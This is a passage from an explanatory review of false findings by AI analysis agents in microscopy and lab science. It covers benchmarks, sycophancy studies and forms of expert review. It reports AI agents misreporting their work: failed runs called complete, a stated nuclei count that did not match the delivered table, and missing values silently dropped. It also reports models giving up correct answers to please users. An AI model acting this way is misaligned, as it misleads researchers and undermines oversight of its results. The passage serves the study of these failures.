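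These percentages count unmet criteria, whether the agent invented a finding or missed one. If the correct count was nine terraces, an agent that reported ten would be marked wrong, and so would an agent that reported eight.

To find out why analysis was so much worse, Cai and colleagues gave nine of the ten combinations the recorded data as files and asked only for the analysis. The share of analysis criteria the agents met rose by 26 percentage points on average, which closed about two thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis. Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-Codex from 44% to 81%. The agents could evidently do much more of the physics than they had at first, but something about running the whole experiment made their analysis worse.

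The cause isn't clear, because several things changed at once. Agents that had scanned too coarsely now had good data, and any that had lost track of the task in a long session now had a short one. The agents also had different tools, and the grader used a different prompt and no longer received a review of the agent's code. Giving each agent its own earlier measurements in a fresh session would separate the effect of bad data from that of a long session. The distinction matters to a laboratory because a fresh session is easy to start, while bad data mean going back to the instrument.

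Even the full version of the test leaves out much of what makes real data hard to interpret. Most of the virtual instruments return exactly the same value whenever the agent repeats a setting, so a feature that is only noise reappears in every scan. On a real microscope, a second scan would usually show that it was noise.

The scores also depend on who wrote the tasks. Cai and colleagues used software to generate 47 more tasks from published papers, and an expert then reviewed the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 3.07 on these tasks, compared with 1.88 on those prepared by experts. The team explains that the automatic tasks are narrower in scope and need fewer judgements in sequence. A laboratory that tested an agent only on such tasks would overestimate its ability.

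Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the newest models in the test. Their developers have since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Zhong and colleagues tested on Alzheimer's data, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

### Three runs of the same analysis

Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) used more recent models in *BIABench* and tested whether an agent gets the same answer when it repeats a task. They recreated 16 tasks from published biological studies. In each task, the agent receives the study's raw images and a biologist's request, and the benchmark scores its output files from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the study's results. Six agents ran each task three times, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model. The same group helped to develop one of these agents, Agentic-J.

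The agents' average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The best agents reached 0.85 to 0.96 on three routine tasks, such as outlining cells in a flat image. On the two hardest tasks, which used three-dimensional images, no agent's average exceeded 0.19. For 40% of agent-task pairs, the score changed by more than 0.2 between identical runs. Variation between runs accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent.

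When Pan and colleagues counted only the best of each agent's three runs, five of the six agents were within 0.04 of one another, while the worst runs differed by 0.18. The agents therefore differed mainly in how bad their worst runs were. One successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which of three runs is best.

Neither a stronger model nor a detailed protocol, written for each task by an expert in image analysis, reliably helped. Switching to Claude Opus 5 raised one agent's average score from 0.58 to 0.65 but left another's almost unchanged. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the cheaper models, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42, so the average hardly changed. Newer versions of the leading models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus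 5.5, have since come out and may be more consistent.

The outcome scores do not isolate false findings. For detecting spots, for example, the benchmark uses F1, as Yang and colleagues did for defects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of real spots that the agent found, $FP$ the number of false spots it reported and $FN$ the number of real ones it missed. Suppose an image has 100 real spots. An agent that finds all of them and adds 50 false ones scores 0.80, and so does an agent that finds 67 and invents none. A biologist would want to know which of these agents had analysed the image.

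### Wrong runs that look sound

The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so users need a way to recognise a failed run. Pan and colleagues tried two signs that users can check without knowing the right answer. One was a process score, which Claude Sonnet 5 gave by judging each run's code, figures and reports against a checklist of good practice. The other was how long the run took.

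Neither process scores nor run length predicted outcome scores well. Across 282 runs, the correlation between process and outcome scores was 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs that had failed almost completely. Among the 70 combinations of agent and task whose runs differed noticeably, the longest run was the best in only 20, slightly less often than chance would predict. Within a single task, there was no consistent relationship between length and score. Runs that scored below 0.1 took twice as long as successful ones, but hard tasks take longer anyway.

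A human expert's scores on the same checklist tracked outcomes no better. A cell biologist reviewed 20 runs without seeing the automated judge's decisions, and the correlation between the process scores and the outcomes was −0.03. Five runs with outcome scores below 0.1 received process scores of 0.74 to 0.82. With only 20 runs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The results suggest that rating procedure is a poor substitute for checking the answer, but they don't show whether an expert can spot a wrong answer, because the biologist rated procedure rather than the correctness of each result.

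The expert and the automated judge agreed on 87% of the 922 checklist items that both decided. Because both passed most items, they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.67, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge was somewhat lenient, passing 27% of the items that the expert failed. That share was highest for items on the agents' choice and use of tools, where it reached half.

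This leniency affects some of the checks that matter most for avoiding false findings. The expert found that in 13 of 19 runs, agents used default settings when they should have estimated the settings from the image. The judge agreed on only a quarter of the runs that both assessed. In 16 of 17 runs, agents also measured brightness without first checking for saturated pixels, which are too bright for the detector to record accurately. The judge was much better at noticing that omission.

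Pan and colleagues describe two failures on the same task in detail. A cancer-related protein forms small bright droplets in cell nuclei, and the agent had to count them for the normal protein and two mutants. An agent called CopilotJ processed all 27 image stacks and closed with a report that it had measured 1,609 nuclei. The table it delivered contained 266, and the reference had 2,062. Its droplet counts were also in the wrong order:

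| Protein | Droplets in the reference | Droplets reported by CopilotJ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 | 94 |
| Mutant 3DBDmut | 23 | 199 |
| Mutant C129A/H144A | 12 | 29 |

In the reference, both mutations reduce the number of droplets, so CopilotJ's finding that 3DBDmut doubles it is clearly false. The volume of its "nuclei" suggests that it had merged neighbouring nuclei. CopilotJ had saved 27 images with its outlines drawn on top, which would have shown the mistake, but it never opened them.

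OpenAI's Codex put the three proteins in the right order but found an average of 1.2 droplets per nucleus for the normal protein instead of 36, because its detector accepted isolated droplets and rejected the dense clusters that held most of them. Codex then reported that C129A/H144A reduced the droplets by about 91%, whereas the reference counts fall by about two thirds. It exaggerated the effect because it missed most of the droplets. Counting only the droplets an agent invents would not reveal this kind of over-interpretation.

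The agents seldom warned users when their analyses failed. In BIABench, 36 runs delivered files, scored below 0.1 and ended with a message from the language model itself. In 32 of them, the message described the work as complete.

### What goes wrong when a model reads an image

Burgess and colleagues looked more closely at what causes such errors, though with models now several generations old. Their benchmark has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about biological microscope images. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 52.8%, compared with 22% for random guessing. Biologists scored 50.3%, mainly because many questions were outside their specialities.

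Three biomedical experts spent at least 45 minutes on each of 30 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looked for the main cause of each error in the model's written reasoning.

| Main cause | Share of the 30 errors |
|---|---|
| Misreading the image | 50% |
| Missing specialist knowledge | 30% |
| Overgeneralising | 13% |
| Other | 7% |

The 13% covers overgeneralising, which in this classification means applying a broad principle without regard to the case, so it is not the rate of over-interpretation. When asked how the cancer risk of a schwannoma, a nerve tumour, compared with that of similar tumours, the model simply looked for a true statement about schwannomas. One of the knowledge errors is closer to over-interpretation. The model correctly identified that a signalling protein formed small dots in the cell, then assumed that the protein must help to transport material inside the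 cell, which the dots did not establish.

The experts looked only at wrong answers, so the percentages show each error type's share of the wrong answers, not how often the model makes such errors. The model also had to choose one of the listed answers, whereas an agent that writes its own report decides how much to claim.

In an early version of the test, GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions correctly without seeing the images. Burgess and colleagues had used a standard method to turn the experts' questions into multiple-choice ones, and GPT-4o could eliminate most of the wrong options from general knowledge or because they were vaguer than the right one. The team rewrote the questions until they were much harder to answer without the images. A microscopy agent that knows the name of the material could likewise describe an image correctly without relying much on the image itself.

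### Checking claims one at a time

A more direct way to measure false findings is to check each claim an agent has made. *Kosmos* (2025), which describes an AI system for autonomous discovery, sets out rules for doing this. For a claim based on data, the evaluator runs their own analysis and marks the claim as supported, refuted or unsure. The numbers don't have to match exactly, as long as the analysis addresses the central idea. For a claim based on the literature, the evaluator checks published papers and marks the claim as refuted if any part is obviously wrong.

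This method is much closer to a false discovery rate than a benchmark score is, because it is calculated over the claims the agent chose to make. An agent gets no credit for the features it found if it also reported many that weren't there.

The share of claims found to be unsupported depends heavily on how evaluators handle those they rate "unsure". Under the rules in *Kosmos*, this rating covers claims that are ambiguous, claims the evaluator doesn't know how to test, and claims for which the new analysis gives unclear or insignificant results. One would expect an over-interpreted claim to give an insignificant result. Suppose evaluators support 80 of 100 claims, refute 10 and are unsure about 10. The share of unsupported claims is 10% if all the unsure ones are sound, 20% if none are, and 11% if the evaluators leave them out.

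Repeating the analysis also can't expose an artefact in the data. If a double tip makes single molecules appear as pairs, an independent analyst will find the same pairs and mark the claim as supported.

### Data with nothing to find

Liu's forecasting experiment included 110 samples with nothing to find, but tests on real images seldom report results for such negative controls. One reason is that some benchmarks, such as BIABench, draw their tasks from published studies, which mostly report positive results.

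Common scoring methods such as F1 are also a poor fit for images with no real spots. In these images, $TP$ and $FN$ are both zero, so the F1 score is 0 whether the agent reports one false spot or a thousand. If the agent correctly reports none, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A developer would have to score these images separately, for example by counting the false spots the agent reports in each.

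Some existing tests include questions of this kind. Burgess and colleagues mention one that asks whether a feature is real or the result of a weak signal. In Q-DevBench, one task asks the agent to look for a charge density wave, a regular ripple in the density of electrons, in the metal CsTi₃Bi₅. Physicists who examined this metal with a scanning tunnelling microscope have reported that it has no such wave, so the right answer is presumably no. Cai and colleagues average their scores over many tasks, so their results don't show how the agents did on this one. They plan to release the grading report for every run, and the reports for the 50 runs on this task would show how often an agent reported a wave.

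## What expert review must do to remove a false finding

Existing tests reveal little about how often microscopy agents report false findings, so a laboratory can't protect itself simply by choosing a better agent and has to rely on expert review. But that term can mean at least five different activities, and some of them leave false claims in place. Suppose an agent has reported a vacancy in MoS₂ where there is really an oxygen atom:

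| Form of review | What the expert does | What happens to the false vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a step | Allows the agent to run its atom-finding tool | It stays, because the tool works as intended |
| Vetoing a claim | Strikes the vacancy out of the report | It goes, and nothing replaces it |
| Correcting a label | Changes "vacancy" to "oxygen" | It goes, but the new label needs its own evidence |
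| Comparing two outputs | Picks the better of two reports | It goes only if the chosen report doesn't contain it |
| Offering a hint | Suggests that the agent consider oxygen | It goes only if the agent gives up its first explanation |

When Yao and colleagues named human feedback as SciLink's safeguard, they described an expert guiding the agent's reasoning, which is closest to a hint.

### Who accepts a result in SciLink

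In SciLink's co-pilot mode, the researcher decides whether a result is good enough to proceed. In autopilot mode, according to PNNL, the system carries out routine steps by itself and refers key decisions to the researcher. In autonomous mode, the agents decide whether a result is good enough to proceed, within defined workflows.

In autopilot mode, a false claim reaches the researcher only if the system treats it as a key decision. An agent has little reason to treat a confident identification of a common defect in a common material that way, but such a claim could well be an over-interpretation.

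SciLink's package documentation calls the middle mode "supervised". Co-pilot is the default when a researcher uses SciLink directly. Other AI tools, such as the coding agent Claude Code, can also use SciLink through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. The default is then autonomous mode, which has no human review, so the researcher has to turn on SciLink's approvals.

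### Consent to an action and review of a conclusion

Some laboratory software requires frequent human approval of an agent's actions but never requires anyone to check whether the agent's conclusions are right. Cai and colleagues built one such system, INSTRMCP, which connects agents to instruments and supplied the virtual laboratory for their physics benchmark. It has three permission modes. In "safe" mode, the agent can only read data and settings. In "unsafe" mode, it can also write and run code in a shared notebook, but the experimentalist must approve each action in a dialog box. In "dangerous" mode, the system approves everything automatically.

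The dialog box protects the sample and the hardware. The agent's analysis code also passes through it, so the experimentalist may spot mistakes in the code. But an experimentalist who clicks "approve" is only allowing the code to run, not endorsing what the agent later writes about the result.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that agents' conclusions need more attention than their actions. Of the grading criteria that agents missed, about 36% were due to errors in quantitative analysis and about 1.5% to errors in operating the instruments. Consent can't explain the low rate of operating errors, because these runs used "dangerous" mode. The dialog box is still worth having, because a single operating error can ruin a sample. For the analysis, Cai and colleagues recommend "human interpretive oversight", which the dialog box does not provide.

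A single approval can also cover a whole series of measurements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched for the best way to make an organic dye. It ran a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the compounds in a sample and weighs their molecules. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the samples and the number of injections, and the agent then chose and interpreted the measurements without further sign-off. The software blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample already waiting in it, but none of these checks concerned the meaning of a spectrum.

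### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Recall the agent that flags 8 real features and 9.5 false ones when it searches 200 candidates for anything interesting. An expert now reviews every flag and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones. The share of accepted findings that are false is

$$\frac{9.5\,(1-c)}{9.5\,(1-c) + 8\,(1-0.1)}$$

where $c$ is the share of false flags that the expert catches.

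| False flags caught | Real findings accepted | False findings accepted | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| 30% | 7.2 | 6.65 | 48% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 2.85 | 28% |
| 96% | 7.2 | 0.38 | 5% |

A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors barely improves the report. Catching only 10% doesn't improve it at all, because the review then removes the same proportion of real findings as false ones.

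For an expert's feedback to remove a false finding, five things have to be true:

1. The error is visible in what the reviewer sees.
2. The expert can tell an artefact from a real feature.
3. The expert judges independently of the agent's confident account.
4. The agent withdraws the claim when the expert corrects it.
5. The expert has time to review the claim.

Shortfalls in these conditions multiply. Suppose 60% of errors are visible, experts recognise 80% of those, the agent's account doesn't sway them in 80% of the cases they would recognise, the agent complies 90% of the time and there is time for 90% of the claims. Each figure sounds respectable, yet the review catches only

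$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 31\%$$

of the errors. To catch 70%, every one of the five would have to hold about 93% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they explain how a careful expert and a cooperative agent could still leave nearly half of the accepted findings false.

### Whether the error is visible

SciLink saves its claims together with figures, numerical results and the chat history, which is enough to expose many errors. If a segmentation tool has merged neighbouring particles, a reviewer who looks at the outlines will probably notice. An artefact in the data file is much harder to see. For example, a reviewer can't tell thermal drift from real strain by studying one finished image.

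Processing can also hide errors. According to a page of links from Harvard Physics, Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, who keeps a diary of his research with coding agents, found that they can drop missing values or replace them with zeros without telling the user. In a map of spectra, a zero at a failed measurement point would look like a dark spot in the sample.

SciLink's adaptive pipelines create a similar difficulty. They apply domain rules strictly at first, then loosen constraints on the implementation if repeated attempts fail to converge. This is a reasonable way to rescue an analysis, but a fit that converged only after the system loosened constraints is weaker evidence than one that converged straight away, so the reviewer needs to know whether any were loosened.

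Better records partly solve the problem. Technion's *AI Science* presents data-to-paper, a platform that lets a reader trace a number in an AI-written manuscript back to the code that produced it. A researcher can also inspect each stage and return to an earlier one. With a similar record, a microscopist could trace a vacancy density back to the brightness threshold and try a stricter one. But the record starts at the data file, so it can't reveal a fault in the imaging itself, such as a double tip.

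A reviewer who takes part in the experiment has a better chance of removing a false finding. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three synchrotron experiments in which people and coding agents studied crystals made of nanoparticles together. An audit of the complete transcripts found that 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. This is good evidence that a second participant contributes to corrections. However, some participants were agents, so the second participant may not have been a person, and an audit of corrections leaves out the errors that everybody missed.

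### Whether the expert can recognise an artefact

Experts make and miss these errors too. In *Assessment of the frequency and nature of erroneous x-ray photoelectron spectroscopy analyses in the scientific literature* (Major, Avval and colleagues, 2020), experienced analysts reviewed about 400 papers that had passed peer review at three good journals. They judged roughly 30% of the analyses to be seriously wrong, and peak fitting was a common source of error.

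The survey can support the case for or against expert review. Authors and peer reviewers let many bad spectra through, but specialists in the technique recognised them. Many scientists who publish such spectra are experts in their material and use the technique only occasionally. A laboratory should therefore choose a reviewer who knows the instrument, because someone who has grown MoS₂ for ten years may never have learned what a damaged tip does to an image.

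Specialists also disagree. From 2004, one group reported stripes in tunnelling microscope images of coated gold nanoparticles, and a body of research on their properties followed. *Critical assessment of the evidence for striped nanoparticles* argued that instrument artefacts and observer bias could account for all the published images of stripes. Its evidence included new scans of uncoated particles, which could not have had stripes in a coating. The original group rejected the criticism. Both sides included people with long experience of the instrument, so another expert opinion would not have settled much. The argument over A-Lab's compounds took a similar course.

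Experts can often contribute most by knowing which measurement would settle the question, as the dye experiment shows. The agent attributed a signal to the product it was looking for, citing the molecule's mass, its spectrum and the control samples. Three organic chemists independently reviewed this evidence and judged it consistent with the product, though other compounds might also have fitted. Liu and colleagues then synthesised the product separately and ran it through the same instrument, where it behaved in the same way. This comparison with a known sample confirmed the identification, which the chemists' opinion had only made more credible.

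### Whether the expert judges independently

An expert who could recognise an artefact in an image alone may miss it after reading an AI agent's confident description of a discovery. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better judgement. Some of the clearest experiments on it come from medical imaging.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced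 were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

Microscopists are probably biased in the same direction, but perhaps not to the same degree. The effect may be weaker because they can look at the raw data, rescan the sample or ask a colleague, whereas the radiologists in the experiment had to give a rating on the spot. But it may also be stronger, because an analysis agent supplies an explanation, figures and references, often for a material that the reviewer has never imaged. The radiologists were making a judgement they had trained for, and the system gave them only a number. Experience reduced their bias but did not remove it, so seniority alone is not enough protection.

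As a simple precaution, the expert can look at the image and write down what it shows before reading the agent's report. The report then can't influence the expert's first judgement, and any disagreement is on record. The expert may still defer to the agent afterwards. The precaution also takes longer than skimming the report and works less well for a large map of spectra.

Independence can also fail if the agent repeats the expert's own ideas. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with a version of a well-known puzzle in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by testing other sets. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12. That set also fits "any increasing numbers", so the test can't distinguish the two rules.

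Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who receives examples chosen to match their current belief becomes surer of it without getting closer to the truth. They tested this prediction on 557 people, using AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback, and concluded that agreeable AI creates "certainty where there should be doubt". A microscopist who suggests that an image shows wrinkles and receives a fluent paragraph about wrinkles is in much the same position.

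### Whether the agent withdraws the claim

A useful agent would drop a claim when the expert gives it a good reason to and keep the claim when the expert is wrong. An agent can fail at either task.

Some agents stick to a belief despite the evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples from chemistry and simulation. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting it. Another proposed a molecule whose predicted nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum contradicted the measured one, and didn't resolve the contradiction. A third got three errors from a simulation because it had mistaken a folder for a file, and never revised any of its six hypotheses. These examples suggest that giving an agent the right evidence isn't always enough to correct its mistake. The agents were working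 alone, so the examples don't show how they would have responded to an expert.

There is more evidence of the opposite failure, sycophancy, in which a model adopts whatever the user seems to believe. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave models hard multiple-choice science questions, then suggested a wrong answer that differed from the model's own. When the model's first answer was right, they recorded how often it switched to the suggestion.

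| Model | Gave up a right answer for the suggestion | Swapped one wrong answer for another |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 3% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 100% |

The right-hand column matters most for expert review because review is supposed to help when the agent has made a mistake. Even o3, which almost never gave up a right answer, accepted a second wrong answer about half the time. If the same happens in microscopy, an agent that has wrongly reported a vacancy could easily accept an expert's wrong suggestion, and their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. The o3 figure rests on only 37 questions, and all these models are now old.

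Newer models still have this problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer and a justification to probability exercises, and every model it tested did worse. Being good at the exercises gave little protection, and some of the top performers became highly vulnerable when the justification was a wrong solution that another model had produced. An agent that reviews another agent's work may be misled in the same way.

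*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that resisting bad suggestions and accepting good ones tend to conflict. Models answered academic multiple-choice questions and then received a suggestion that contradicted their answer. In half the cases the model was right and the suggestion wrong, and in the other half the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time.

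When a suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. Opus 5 otherwise looks safer because it resists pressure, but a laboratory that chose it for that reason might also get an agent that ignores corrections. Instructions to be less sycophantic didn't solve this, because models that followed users less also followed reliable sources less. Telling the model that the user would never see its answer didn't solve it either.

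These percentages combine good and bad changes of answer, so they don't measure how well a model tells the two apart. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may reject a suggestion because it evaluated the suggestion critically or because it had high confidence in its first answer. A better test for expert review would separately count how often the agent drops a false claim after a correct objection and how often it drops a true claim after a mistaken one.

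How an expert words an objection probably matters. Shapira and colleagues found that models were particularly likely to adopt an answer that a lookup tool had returned, and nearly as likely when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. An agent should therefore be more likely to change its finding if the expert writes "The spectrum at this site has an oxygen signal" than "I think it's oxygen". The expert's credentials may matter less. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong belief almost as often when the user claimed to be a beginner as when the user claimed to be advanced, and the difference was at most 4.4% for any model. Those were older models, and other work finds that models do respond to the standing of outside sources.

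An agent's deference to an expert can also change the analysis itself. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. An expert who tells an agent what to expect may therefore get back a new analysis that appears to confirm that expectation.

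*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent must tie each change in its belief to a recorded piece of evidence. An expert could then see whether the agent dropped a claim because of a measurement or simply because someone objected. In the paper's tests, the hypotheses that the agent ended up supporting had started with much the same ratings as those it rejected, so the verdicts came from how the agent read the evidence and not from its first guess. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the agent reads the evidence correctly.

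A simpler answer is to let the expert delete the claim. Correcting that report then no longer depends on the agent's cooperation, and in the illustrative calculation the review would catch 35% of errors instead of 31%. The claim also has to be removed from the agent's notes and from any simulation or follow-up measurement the agent has already planned, or it may return.

### The expert's hint in SciLink's graphene example

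Yao and colleagues demonstrated expert feedback on an atomic-resolution image of reduced graphene oxide, a sheet of carbon atoms with many defects and some leftover oxygen. SciLink separated the image into patterns and found patches of high current. It took the high current as a sign that more electron states were available there, and claimed that the patches were disordered regions containing oxygen groups or faults in the carbon lattice.

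The expert then told the agent to "consider the role of intervalley electron scattering and lattice corrugations". Corrugations are ripples in the sheet. Intervalley scattering is a change in an electron's state of motion that happens mainly at sharp, atom-sized defects. The agent added the hypothesis that nanoscale wrinkles were causing the electronic variations, but it did not withdraw its original claim. Both claims went to the literature search and scored 3 out of 5 for novelty. SciLink then recommended simulations of oxygen defects and of a wrinkled sheet.

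The feedback therefore added a second claim without removing the first. The expert had asked the agent to consider a possibility, not to drop a claim, so the agent didn't fail. But nobody told the agent it was wrong, so the example isn't evidence that feedback removes over-interpretation. The equal novelty scores also don't help to choose between the explanations.

The hint did have some value because it named a rival explanation. An agent that had weakened its first claim in response would have over-interpreted less. Both explanations can also be true, since a sheet can have oxygen on its wrinkles.

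A more pointed question would have been whether electronic differences caused the patches at all. In a tunnelling microscope, the current rises roughly tenfold when the gap between tip and surface shrinks by a tenth of a nanometre. If the tip stayed at a fixed height, a wrinkle could look bright because it was closer to the tip. Both of the agent's hypotheses assume that the electronic states vary, so neither covers this possibility. Measuring how the current changes with voltage, both on the patches and away from them, would help test it.

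The other half of the hint also suggests a test. Intervalley scattering around atom-sized defects produces a distinctive repeating pattern with a period about 1.7 times that of the graphene lattice. Smooth wrinkles don't normally produce this pattern. SciLink's tools look for repeating patterns, so the agent could have checked whether this one was stronger in the bright patches. If it was, that would favour atom-sized defects over smooth wrinkles. The expert's knowledge would then have led to new evidence as well as changing the list of explanations.

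### Whether there is time to review every claim

An agent keeps working after the expert goes home. During the dye experiment, the longest gap between the researcher's messages was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results, or about one result every half hour, using one instrument that needs several minutes for each sample. Agents that only analyse existing data, the main concern of *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, don't have to wait for an instrument.

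Careful review is slow. The experts who diagnosed a language model's errors on biological images spent at least 45 minutes on each. At that rate, the 16 results would take 12 hours. Checking a routine result is usually much quicker than diagnosing an error, so this estimate is pessimistic, but one expert could still fall behind a single instrument.

When an expert can review only some claims, the result depends on how the laboratory treats the rest. Suppose the expert who catches 70% of false flags has time to review half of the 17.5 flags, picked at random. If the laboratory accepts the rest without review, 45% of its accepted findings are false, compared with 28% under full review. If it sets the rest aside, the figure stays at 28%, but it accepts only 3.6 real findings instead of 7.2. An autonomous system could reasonably set unreviewed claims aside by labelling them and keeping them out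 of later decisions.

Laboratories can also make better use of review time by choosing what to check. If the researcher had approved each of the dye agent's 465 tool calls, at one minute per call, the work would have taken nearly eight hours, mostly on steps that did not affect whether the conclusions were right. The chemists could instead concentrate on checking the product's identification, because the ranking of every sample depended on it. Claims with high novelty scores also deserve early attention. If false features are less likely than real ones to match earlier reports, an hour spent on the claims SciLink scores as most novel will catch more errors than an hour spent on the least novel.

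## Experiments on whether expert feedback reduces false findings

No published trial appears to have measured how many false findings an analysis agent reports with and without expert review of the same data. In several experiments, experts worked with AI on images and spectra, but the researchers measured other things, such as missed defects, experts' preferences or working time. The closest evidence is a before-and-after result on a single image of nanocubes.

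### Training a defect detector on experts' corrections

Yang and colleagues' system, PhyEvo-Mic-RSI, finds crystal defects in electron microscope images. A physics-based method proposes defect locations by detecting breaks in the crystal's regular pattern. Experts correct these proposals, and a small neural network learns from both the proposals and the corrections. The system then tries changes to its own analysis program and keeps those that improve its score.

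The two experts divided the 154 cases between them, correcting 152, accepting one and rejecting one. A correction could involve adding a missed defect, moving one or deleting one, and Yang and colleagues don't say how many there were of each, so the 152 corrections can't be read as a count of cases with false findings. The type of error is clear only for the 21 cases in which the physics-based method had found nothing, which were misses. The experts saw the method's proposals as they worked, so automation bias may have led them to leave some false defects in place.

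The network could learn more from the experts about defects it had missed than about spots it had wrongly labelled as defects. Training treated each defect that an expert marked as a positive example and the rest of the image as unknown, so an expert had no direct way to teach the network that a particular spot was not a defect.

On tungsten diselenide, the network's F1 score was 64.3% when it was trained on both kinds of label and 3.7% when it was trained on the experts' labels alone, so the physics-based labels were essential. Yang and colleagues don't report a network trained on the physics-based labels alone, so their results don't show what the experts added.

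They then built a program that starts from the physics-based list of defects and uses the network's output to decide which to keep. They fitted it on 32 of the tungsten diselenide images, used another 22 to choose between versions, and tested the chosen version on the remaining 53.

| Method | F1 on the 53 test images |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 64.7% |
| Half the points from the network, half from physics | 68.8% |
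| Physics-based method alone | 72.0% |
| Control fitted with the same labels, without the network's evidence | 74.8% |
| Final program | 78.7% |

F1 falls with both false detections and misses, so the figure to look for is precision, the share of reported defects that are real:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Yang and colleagues define precision but publish only F1. An F1 score of 78.7% is compatible with any precision from 65% to 100%. The test images contained 7,969 reference defects, so the program could have found all of them and reported about 4,300 false ones, or found about 5,200 and reported no false ones.

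The way the program works narrows this down. It could swap some of the physics-based defects for other candidates or delete them, but it could not lengthen the list. Precision and F1 are related by

$$P = \frac{F_1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N_{\text{real}}}{N_{\text{reported}}}\right)$$

where $N_{\text{real}}$ is the number of reference defects and $N_{\text{reported}}$ the length of the program's list. If the list is no longer than before and F1 is higher, precision must be higher too, by a factor of at least 78.7/72.0, or about 1.09. For example, if 30% of the physics-based detections were false, the program would have cut that to about 23% or less. This assumes that the list it edited was the same one that scored 72.0% on its own.

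Human labels probably did reduce false detections here, but most of the improvement can't be confidently attributed to the two experts. The rise from 72.0% to 74.8% was due to the labels used to fit the program, which came from the developers of an earlier system, EMSeek. The other 3.9 points came from the network, which had learned from the physics-based method as well as from the experts. No expert reviewed the results on the test images before Yang and colleagues scored them, so the experiment is about training a detector, not checking its findings.

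The system's most striking improvement was in finding boundaries between regions of a material, where its average coverage rose from 5.1% to 72.1%. Coverage is the share of expert-marked boundary pixels that the system also selects. The system could select at most 10% of each image at every stage, so it could not raise its coverage just by selecting more pixels. But coverage measures only missed boundary pixels, and wrongly selected pixels lower it only by using up part of the 10% limit.

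### Feedback on one image of nanocubes

Yang and colleagues also describe a case in which a user criticised an analysis directly. The software had outlined only 11 particles in an image of 19 closely packed nanocubes, and the user objected that the merged boundaries were implausible. An AI agent then found that the method had ignored the dark seams between the cubes, and rewrote it to follow them.

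The published F1 scores, 33.3% before and 87.8% after, are enough to work out the number of false outlines:

| | Particles reported | Matched a real cube | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feedback | 11 | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| After the feedback | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |

The number of missed cubes also fell from 14 to 1. The feedback identified a fault without giving the answer, and the agent found the cause itself, which is how developers hope expert review will work.

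It is still only one image, which the researchers had already inspected and which they present as a diagnostic example. They did not test whether the agent would have improved as much if someone had just told it to try again. The error was also easy to see in the outlines, whereas an oxygen atom in place of a sulfur atom is not easy to see.

### Overriding an AI's comparisons of spectra

Experts can also correct an AI's judgements while an experiment is running. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, tested this on recorded data from a thin film of lead titanate. In the original measurements, the tip of a scanning probe microscope applied a changing voltage at each point and recorded the film's response as a loop. An algorithm chose which point to look at next in order to find large, clean loops.

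Instead of giving the algorithm a formula for a good loop, an expert compared loops in pairs and voted for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking sports teams from match results, turned the votes into a score $u$ for each loop:

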